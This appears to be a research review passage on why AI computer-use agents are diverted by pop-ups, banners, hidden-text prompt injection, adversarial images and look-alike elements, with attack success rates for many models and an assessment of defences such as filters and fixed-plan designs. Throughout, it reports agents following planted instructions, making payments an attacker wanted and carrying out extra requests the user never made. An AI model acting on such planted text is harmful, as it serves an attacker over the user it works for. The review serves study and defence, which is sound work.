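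The standard text was already highly effective without the guesses. It presented the click as a step required to complete the task. Wang and colleagues compared it with other advertisements, giving the agents both text and screenshots. The agents never clicked an ordinary coffee advertisement. When the advertisement was built around a guess at the user's task, as in the 2024 study, GPT-4o clicked it in 4.2% of tasks and Claude in 3.2%. Mentioning a likely goal had little effect alone, but it increased clicks when the message also gave the agent a reason to click. This supports the broader interpretation of the alarm, in which apparent usefulness matters more than a shared topic.

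Agents that received only the page's text still often clicked the standard advertisement, so it did not need to be visually conspicuous. When GPT-4o used marked screenshots, it clicked an advertisement covering 4% of the screen in 38.0% of tasks, one covering 8% in 94.0% and one covering 12% in 94.4%, a pattern that fits a visibility threshold.

A relevant advertisement can also influence an agent that doesn't click on it. In the hotel-booking experiment by Stöckl and Nitu, agents often mentioned details from a banner in their recommendations but ignored its button and selected a hotel from the ordinary list. A study that counts only clicks would miss this effect.

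### Do newer agents still respond?

Shi and colleagues ran the closest recent replication, on 45 shopping tasks. They compared pop-ups and banners that carried a generic message with ones whose message another model had written to fit the user's actual goal, which Wang and colleagues had not used. The agents received a screenshot and a text description of the page, along with a brief warning that websites might not be trustworthy. The table shows how often the agents clicked the pop-up or banner in runs where it appeared.

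| Agent | Generic banner | Banner fitted to goal | Generic pop-up | Pop-up fitted to goal |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 34% | 53% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 47% | 58% | 84% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 0% | 21% | 100% | 100% |

The banners provide the cleaner comparison because both versions had the same visual style. No agent clicked the generic banner, but three of the five clicked the one that mentioned the goal. The pop-ups' button labels changed along with the message, so the increase may not be due to the message alone. The new messages may also have been more inviting in other ways, as with the rewritten pop-ups in *EVA*.

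Claude Sonnet 4.5 never clicked either banner but always clicked the pop-up fitted to the goal. An agent can ignore a banner but has to deal with a pop-up because it interrupts the page, so some clicks on pop-ups may be attempts to get past them. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) makes a similar criticism of earlier tests, in which agents often had no way to dismiss the pop-up. Its own pop-ups fit the agent's current screen, but either of two buttons dismisses them, and only a click on the accepting button counts as a diversion.

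Under stricter safety instructions, GPT-5.1 also avoided the generic pop-up and banner when it received only a screenshot, so its near-immunity did not depend on the text description. Shi and colleagues did not repeat this test with messages tailored to the goal.

Other results for recent agents vary widely. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, found that persuasive elements diverted six models in an average of 25% of tasks, with rates ranging from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Small changes to the interface or context often doubled the rate. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) recreated several earlier tests by hand, including one modelled on Korgul and colleagues' that used buttons aligned with the user's task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each resisted in all 20 runs.

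With no diversions in twenty runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. GPT-5.4 also completed none of its ten email tasks, so its resistance there is weaker evidence of how it would behave while succeeding. In the other ten runs, which used a leave request form, both models completed the task every time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored the task-aligned buttons but still missed 22.2% of targets when Yang and colleagues added icons chosen by a search. Training may have made the model less likely to click on text that invites a click without making it much better at telling similar icons apart. The two results are not directly comparable, because the search had many attempts at each screenshot. In its first three attempts, the search misled the model on only 7.0% of screenshots.

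### Where the parallel with human search ends

Agents respond to elements that look like the target much as people do. McDonald and colleagues' participants often mistook look-alike letters for the target, and agents click icons chosen to resemble the target much more often than random ones. But the experiments on agents mainly recorded clicks, which cannot show whether the wrong icon captured the agent's attention or the agent compared two icons and misjudged them.

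A message that mentions the goal is different because people have to read it before they can know that it concerns their task. Its meaning therefore cannot explain why they looked at it first. In terms of Guided Search, the message would affect them only after selection.

Relevance also affects agents that work without images. In *No More, No Less*, Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026) tested agents that type commands and read text. Each task left out some necessary information, which the agent could find in a file or in a command's output. Next to that information was a request for something the user had not asked for, such as saving an extra file. The researchers varied how closely this request was related to the task.

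MiniMax-M2.7 ignored 88% of requests unrelated to the task, 68% of those that matched only the surrounding files and 50% of those that closely fitted the task. Qwen-3.6-35B showed the same trend. Both models were also 9 to 19 points more likely to carry out a request when it appeared next to the useful information. This pattern resembles the human finding that task-relevant distractors interfere most, but neither salience nor visual search could have produced it in these models.

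The agents often completed the user's task and also carried out the extra request. In visual search, attending to a distractor usually delays the response to the target. These agents kept track of the target and seem to have treated the request as part of the task. Stronger models were not always more selective. GPT-5.5 ignored only 27% of the irrelevant requests and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12%, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.7.

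One could extend contingent capture to language by counting words among the properties an agent looks for. This is reasonable for labels. If the user asks for the "Save" button, another button labelled "Save" matches the target's description much as a red cue matches a red target. It is less reasonable for a message explaining why the agent should click, because the match depends on what the agent infers from the message. The alarm in the 2024 study did not have to share any word, shape or location with the target. A version of contingent capture broad enough to include the alarm would predict only that agents click on things that seem useful for their task, which one would also expect if attention played no part.

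## Diversion by text that the agent reads and obeys

An agent could click a pop-up that neither stands out nor looks like the target. It may correctly identify both the user's task and the distractor, then follow the distractor's text as if the user had written it. On this explanation, the agent is diverted because it gives on-screen text an authority that only the user should have.

Agents can easily make this mistake because a model receives the user's goal and the contents of the screen as a single sequence of tokens, and developers train models to follow instructions. In a standard agent, as Foerster and colleagues note, the model that chooses the actions reads untrusted material at every step, so a planted instruction can affect any of its decisions.

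An agent has to follow some on-screen instructions to complete its task, so it cannot avoid diversion by ignoring them all. A form may require dates in a certain format, and a website may not let visitors continue until they answer a cookie notice. The agent has to judge which instructions serve the user's goal. It may wrongly treat a command as binding just because it is on the screen, or it may believe a false claim about what the task requires. In the second case the agent is still trying to help the user, so "obedience" describes the mistake less well.

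One way to test the explanation is to replace the screenshot with a text description, which removes the distractor's colour and size. Another is to keep the screenshot but add a text list of the available actions, so that the agent no longer has to work out what it can click. Diversions caused by misreading the screen should then become rarer. Neither test can prove that the agent is obeying the distractor's words, because those words can resemble the user's goal in a text description as well as in a screenshot.

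### Making the screen easier to read

Ma and colleagues ran the second test in 2024, on models that are now old. They made 1,198 screens with harmless distractions: 662 pop-ups, 250 pages of search results, 176 pages of recommended products and 110 chat windows. Each of ten models received a goal and a screenshot and had to choose the next action. In another condition, the model also received a list of the available actions, with the correct ones unmarked. The table shows the results for pop-ups, where the correct action was to close or decline the box.

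| Model | Input | Correct | Distracted | Invalid |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | Screenshot | 86.6% | 6.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | Screenshot and list | 73.0% | 26.0% | 0.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshot | 77.3% | 11.9% | 10.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Screenshot and list | 77.9% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4V | Screenshot | 67.4% | 6.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4V | Screenshot and list | 83.3% | 16.3% | 0.5% |

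The list of actions increased distraction in nine of the ten models. Salience does not predict this, because a list presents every action in the same plain format, which should, if anything, make a conspicuous button stand out less.

Part of the increase may be relabelling. If a model tries to accept the pop-up's offer but describes the button badly, its answer counts as invalid, whereas the same attempt counts as distracted when the model chooses from a list. This could explain the whole increase for Claude, whose invalid answers fell by 10.3 percentage points while its distracted answers rose by 9.8. But GPT-4o's correct answers fell by 13.6 points, so relabelling can explain at most part of its increase, and the list must have led it to follow some pop-ups that it would otherwise have closed.

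Ma and colleagues also had models write their own list of possible actions before choosing one. The share of GPT-4o's answers that were distracted rose to 16.1%, even though 45.6% of its answers were now invalid. So the increase does not depend on the researchers supplying the list.

Besides changing how easy the screen is to read, a list turns an open question into a multiple-choice one and separates a button's name from the box that explains what the button does. An agent might therefore choose the wrong button because it has lost track of the context, without obeying any text on the screen.

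The effect also varied with the type of screen. On the product pages, the list reduced distraction from 8.0% to 5.7% for GPT-4o and from 21.6% to 14.2% for Claude. A shopper's goal names a kind of product, so a list of product names makes the right choice easier to recognise. The name of a button that closes a pop-up is unrelated to the user's goal. This difference may explain why lists helped on product pages and did harm on pop-ups, but it does not explain the results on search pages, where GPT-4o's distraction rose from 2.4% to 15.2% and Claude's stayed at 3.6%.

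The chat windows come closest to testing whether the agent obeys text on the screen. The user wanted one thing, and messages in the chat gave instructions for another. With only a screenshot, GPT-4o gave an invalid answer 60.9% of the time and followed the messages 19.1% of the time. Adding the list raised its correct answers from 24.5% to 67.3% but did not stop it from following the messages, which it did more often, in 30.0% of cases.

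### Pop-ups without a picture

Ma and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that cannot process images. It received the available actions as text and chose a distracting one on 54.3% of the pop-ups and 61.8% of the chats. Diversion can therefore be common without visual input. The result does not show how much vision adds, because the model could not take the test with screenshots.

A later benchmark found much less distraction from pop-ups presented as text. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted advertisements, surveys and notifications into the accessibility trees that agents received. They saved the agent's instructions, history and current screen just before a decision, then gave the same state to each of 13 models. A judge model assessed whether each model's next action was faithful to the task.

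Eleven of the models acted on the pop-up in about 2% of cases or fewer, and GPT-4o never did. The exceptions were Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 8.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 15.0%. The judge agreed with human annotators on only about 76% of 160 sampled cases, which included other kinds of error as well as pop-ups. Small differences between models therefore mean little, but the judge would have had to miss many diversions for these models' true rates to be as high as Llama's.

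These results count against a simple version of the obedience explanation, in which a model acts on any suggestion it reads. Zhang and colleagues propose that agents may be safer when they receive pop-ups as text than as images. But they did not show the models the same pop-ups in screenshots, so they could not separate the effect of the format from that of the content. In earlier attack studies, agents that read page text often clicked the pop-ups and advertisements, so text input alone does not protect them.

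The pop-ups' content is a more likely reason for the difference. The *MIRAGE-Bench* pop-ups were ordinary notices, while the most effective ones in the attack studies made a click seem necessary. The available choices also differed. Llama chose from a short list in which every option concerned the pop-up. The accessibility trees described whole pages and probably still included the controls the agent needed to continue its task, which would give it less reason to respond to a pop-up.

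### Instructions that people cannot see

Some planted instructions are invisible on the screen, so they have no visual salience. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on real websites. Both used text that software could read but visitors could not see. In the first, the text presented a payment as necessary for the agent's coding task. Zscaler tested its own agent with 26 models, and four made the payment, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini.

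Salience and visual resemblance cannot explain those four payments. The models may have been obeying the command in the text, but the text also contained a false claim about the task, and a model that believed the claim could have paid to help the user.

The second campaign used a website that imitated a well-known cryptocurrency service, with hidden text instructing agents to treat it as the authoritative site. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the site legitimate when they had nothing to compare it with, but when Zscaler supplied the real site as a reference, the fake one fooled none of the models. The reference should have made little difference if the models had been following the hidden text as a command. They seem instead to have treated it as evidence about the site and given it less weight once they had better evidence.

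Hidden text can affect only agents that read a page's code or a description generated from it, because the text doesn't appear in screenshots. These cases show that language models can be diverted without vision, but they don't show what usually diverts an agent that works from screenshots alone.

### Being influenced and acting on it

An agent can respond to planted content without carrying out what the attacker wants. *AgentHijack* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on 120 cases each, using images designed to make agents run an unwanted command. It checked first whether the model produced the intended text, then whether the agent's software recognised that text as an action, and finally whether the action had its intended effect on the computer.

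| Stage | Share of cases |
|---|---:|
| The model produces the intended text | 84.5% |
| The software accepts it as the intended action | 47.0% |
| The action has its intended effect | 20.3% |

Counting only the text gives a success rate four times as high as checking the computer afterwards. Liu and colleagues describe the first measure as offline and the second as online, so part of the difference may come from the change of setting.

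An agent can fail at the second or third stage without resisting the text. It may produce the unwanted command in a form that the software cannot use, or carry out the steps in the wrong order. An agent that is bad at using a computer can therefore appear safer than it is. An agent can also carry out an unwanted command and still finish the user's task, as happened in some of these runs, so a study that measured only task success would miss the diversion.

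The researchers used their access to the models' internal workings to compute images that pushed each model towards a chosen output. The images contained no readable instruction, so the models cannot have been obeying text. Conspicuousness doesn't explain the results either, since it would not make a model produce one particular command. Such images are therefore a separate cause of diversion, and because they depend on deliberate optimisation, we can infer little from them about what happens on ordinary screens.

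### Defences as tests of the cause

A defence that works can help show why the agent was diverted. The table gives the effect each of four defences should have under each explanation.

| Defence | If the cause is salience | If the cause is resemblance | If the cause is obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the agent to ignore pop-ups | Little effect if capture is automatic | Little effect on close look-alikes | Fewer diversions, if the agent can tell whose words it is reading |
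| Train the agent to follow only the user | Little effect | Little effect | Far fewer diversions |
| Filter out text that looks like an instruction | Little effect | Little effect | Far fewer diversions |
| Fix the plan before anything reads the screen | A planned click can still go to a conspicuous wrong element | A planned click can still go to a look-alike | Planted commands cannot add actions |

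Instructing agents not to be diverted has worked poorly. The 2024 pop-up study found that asking agents to ignore pop-ups was ineffective. When Ma and colleagues prompted Llama to prioritize the user's goal, its distraction rate on pop-ups fell only from 54.3% to 51.0%, and it gave fewer correct answers. On the chats, its distraction rate rose from 61.8% to 70.9%.

This failure is consistent with salience and resemblance, but it does not rule out obedience. A model cannot apply a rule about whose instructions to follow if it cannot tell who wrote them. Ma and colleagues therefore tried training Llama to make that distinction. In each training example, a special token marked one of several competing inputs, and the model learned to respond to the marked one. In the test, the token marked the user's goal.

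The trained model followed the wrong directions in 59 of the 110 chats, down from 68, and chose correctly in 45, up from 35. Its distraction rate on pop-ups barely changed, at 55.7%. The obedience explanation predicts an improvement on the chats, where the distractor was directions from someone other than the user. But the improvement was small, and the model was still diverted in more than half of the chats.

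Ma and colleagues suggest that the pop-ups were harder because closing a box has little connection in meaning with the user's goal. A model can know whose goal matters and still not realise that it has to close the box first. If they are right, some clicks on pop-ups are planning errors and can be explained without obedience or capture.

Improvement after training is evidence of obedience only if the training was specific to instructions. Huynh and colleagues also reduced distraction in Qwen2.5-VL with consistency training, but their distractors were irrelevant images that contained no instructions.

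Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes a more specific safeguard, a filter that inspects material before the model acts on it and flags anything that looks like a planted instruction. In a coding test, this filter alone reduced successful attacks from 9.26% to 2.05% of attempts. In a browser test, Anthropic combined it with a second safeguard that blocks dangerous actions, and successful attacks fell from 29 in 1,100 attempts to none.

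The coding result is the better evidence about causes, because a safeguard that blocks dangerous actions would stop them whatever prompted them. The result shows that recognising planted instructions prevents many of the diversions they cause. But every test item contained a planted instruction, so the result does not show how many wrong clicks on ordinary screens come from obeying on-screen text.

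### A plan that planted text cannot change

The most informative defence is the one Foerster and colleagues adapted from CaMeL, a design for agents that work with text. A planner writes the whole plan as a program, without seeing the screen. A separate model looks at the screen, but it can only answer questions in the program, such as whether a cookie notice is visible or where the checkout button is. Ordinary software runs the program and follows whichever branch fits the answers.

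The planner has to prepare for screens it cannot see, so it writes long programs. On average, they contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, and roughly half of each program consisted of fallbacks that did not run. Foerster and colleagues found that the planner needed detailed guidance to write programs that gather information about the screen and check assumptions before acting. With this guidance, one version of the agent solved 35 of 60 tasks within three attempts, compared with 11 without it.

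The design greatly reduces performance. On the 109 automatically scored tasks that an ordinary agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved, the protected version succeeded on 31 at the first attempt and on 62 within five attempts. The claim that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance is based on the second figure, so it holds only if someone can pick out the successful attempt.

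The design works to some extent, which suggests that many tasks do not require an agent to choose its next step from what it reads on the screen. Foerster and colleagues conclude that computer tasks depend less on reacting to the screen than researchers had assumed.

The protection against new commands follows from the design, so it is not experimental evidence of why ordinary agents fail. The remaining weakness, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, is more revealing. An attacker who deceives the model that looks at the screen can still steer the program down the wrong branch.

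They demonstrated this with a false element that the model mistook for one the plan called for, and separately with computed changes to an image. They also tested two checks, one that compared the model's answer with the page's code and one that used a second model's judgment. The code check stopped some versions of the false element but missed others. The computed images got past even the strictest setting of the second-model check, which also raised many false alarms on harmless screens.

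The false element diverted the agent even though the plan was fixed in advance, which suggests that obedience is not the only cause of diversion. Resemblance to an expected element can be enough, even when the model that makes the plan reads nothing on the screen. The element's words, and not only its appearance, may have misled the agent. Foerster and colleagues did not vary how conspicuous the element was, so salience may also have contributed.

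### Current rates for computer use

The best-protected agents are no longer diverted at the high rates seen in 2024. In Anthropic's test of computer use, published in September 2026, an automated attacker had 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and could refine its attacks against those same scenarios. An attempt succeeded if the model followed the planted instruction. Some models were tested both with and without reasoning before they acted.

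| Model | Reasoning | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Yes | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 0.18% | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | No | 3.57% | 3.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Yes | 2.25% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No | 4.86% | 1.04% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Yes | 2.50% | 1.93% |

Claude Fable 5.1's rate is based on two successes in 2,800 attempts. One of them came from an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in its place when another safeguard blocks a request. The 2024 study counted clicks on pop-ups and used a different procedure, so the difference between the two rates does not measure how much progress has been made. Even so, the difference is far too large to treat the old figures as current.

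Reasoning before acting made Opus 5 much more resistant. This fits the idea that an agent has to work out whether an instruction serves the user, although the successes came from only a few scenarios. But step-by-step reasoning made the small open models that Zhou and colleagues tested more susceptible to misleading captions.

The filter also helped less here than in the coding test, making a large difference only for Sonnet 5 without reasoning. It may be worse at detecting instructions in screenshots than in text, but there were also few successful attacks left for it to prevent.

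Browser agents have also improved. Anthropic had earlier reported an attack success rate of 8.0% against Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser, and 1.4% with improved safeguards. In the September 2026 test, the rate for Fable 5.1 was 2.64% without the safeguards and zero with them. The two tests used different attacks, so comparing them shows the direction of the change but not its exact size.

A benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan contains 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models, spread over 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. Anthropic reports that the probability of at least one success in 15 attempts is 1.0% for its Fable 5.1 and 9.2% for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another developer. For most of the others it is between 24% and 53%. The conditions were not identical, since Gray Swan tested other companies' models through their public services,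 which may have had different safeguards.

In this benchmark, injection succeeded against Fable 5.1 most often in computer use, at 4.1% within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and zero for tool use. Visual input may not be the reason, because the attacks also differed between the three settings. The ranking seems to depend on the test, since the automated attacker had far more success in the coding test than in computer use, mostly against the older model that stands in for Fable 5.1.

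TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that failure rates in OpenAI's tests were low when an injection reached the model directly and higher when it arrived through tools or external content, which is how an agent would usually encounter it. OpenAI describes its later GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. A jailbreak is an attempt by the user to make a model break its rules, so this improvement does not show how the model responds to instructions planted on a screen.

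Such figures go out of date as attackers find new methods. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Claude Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. The September report gives the same model 4.8%, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added and the active safeguards changed. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Models are also replaced quickly. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 in November.

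A low injection rate does not mean that nothing on the screen can divert an agent, because these tests count only planted instructions.
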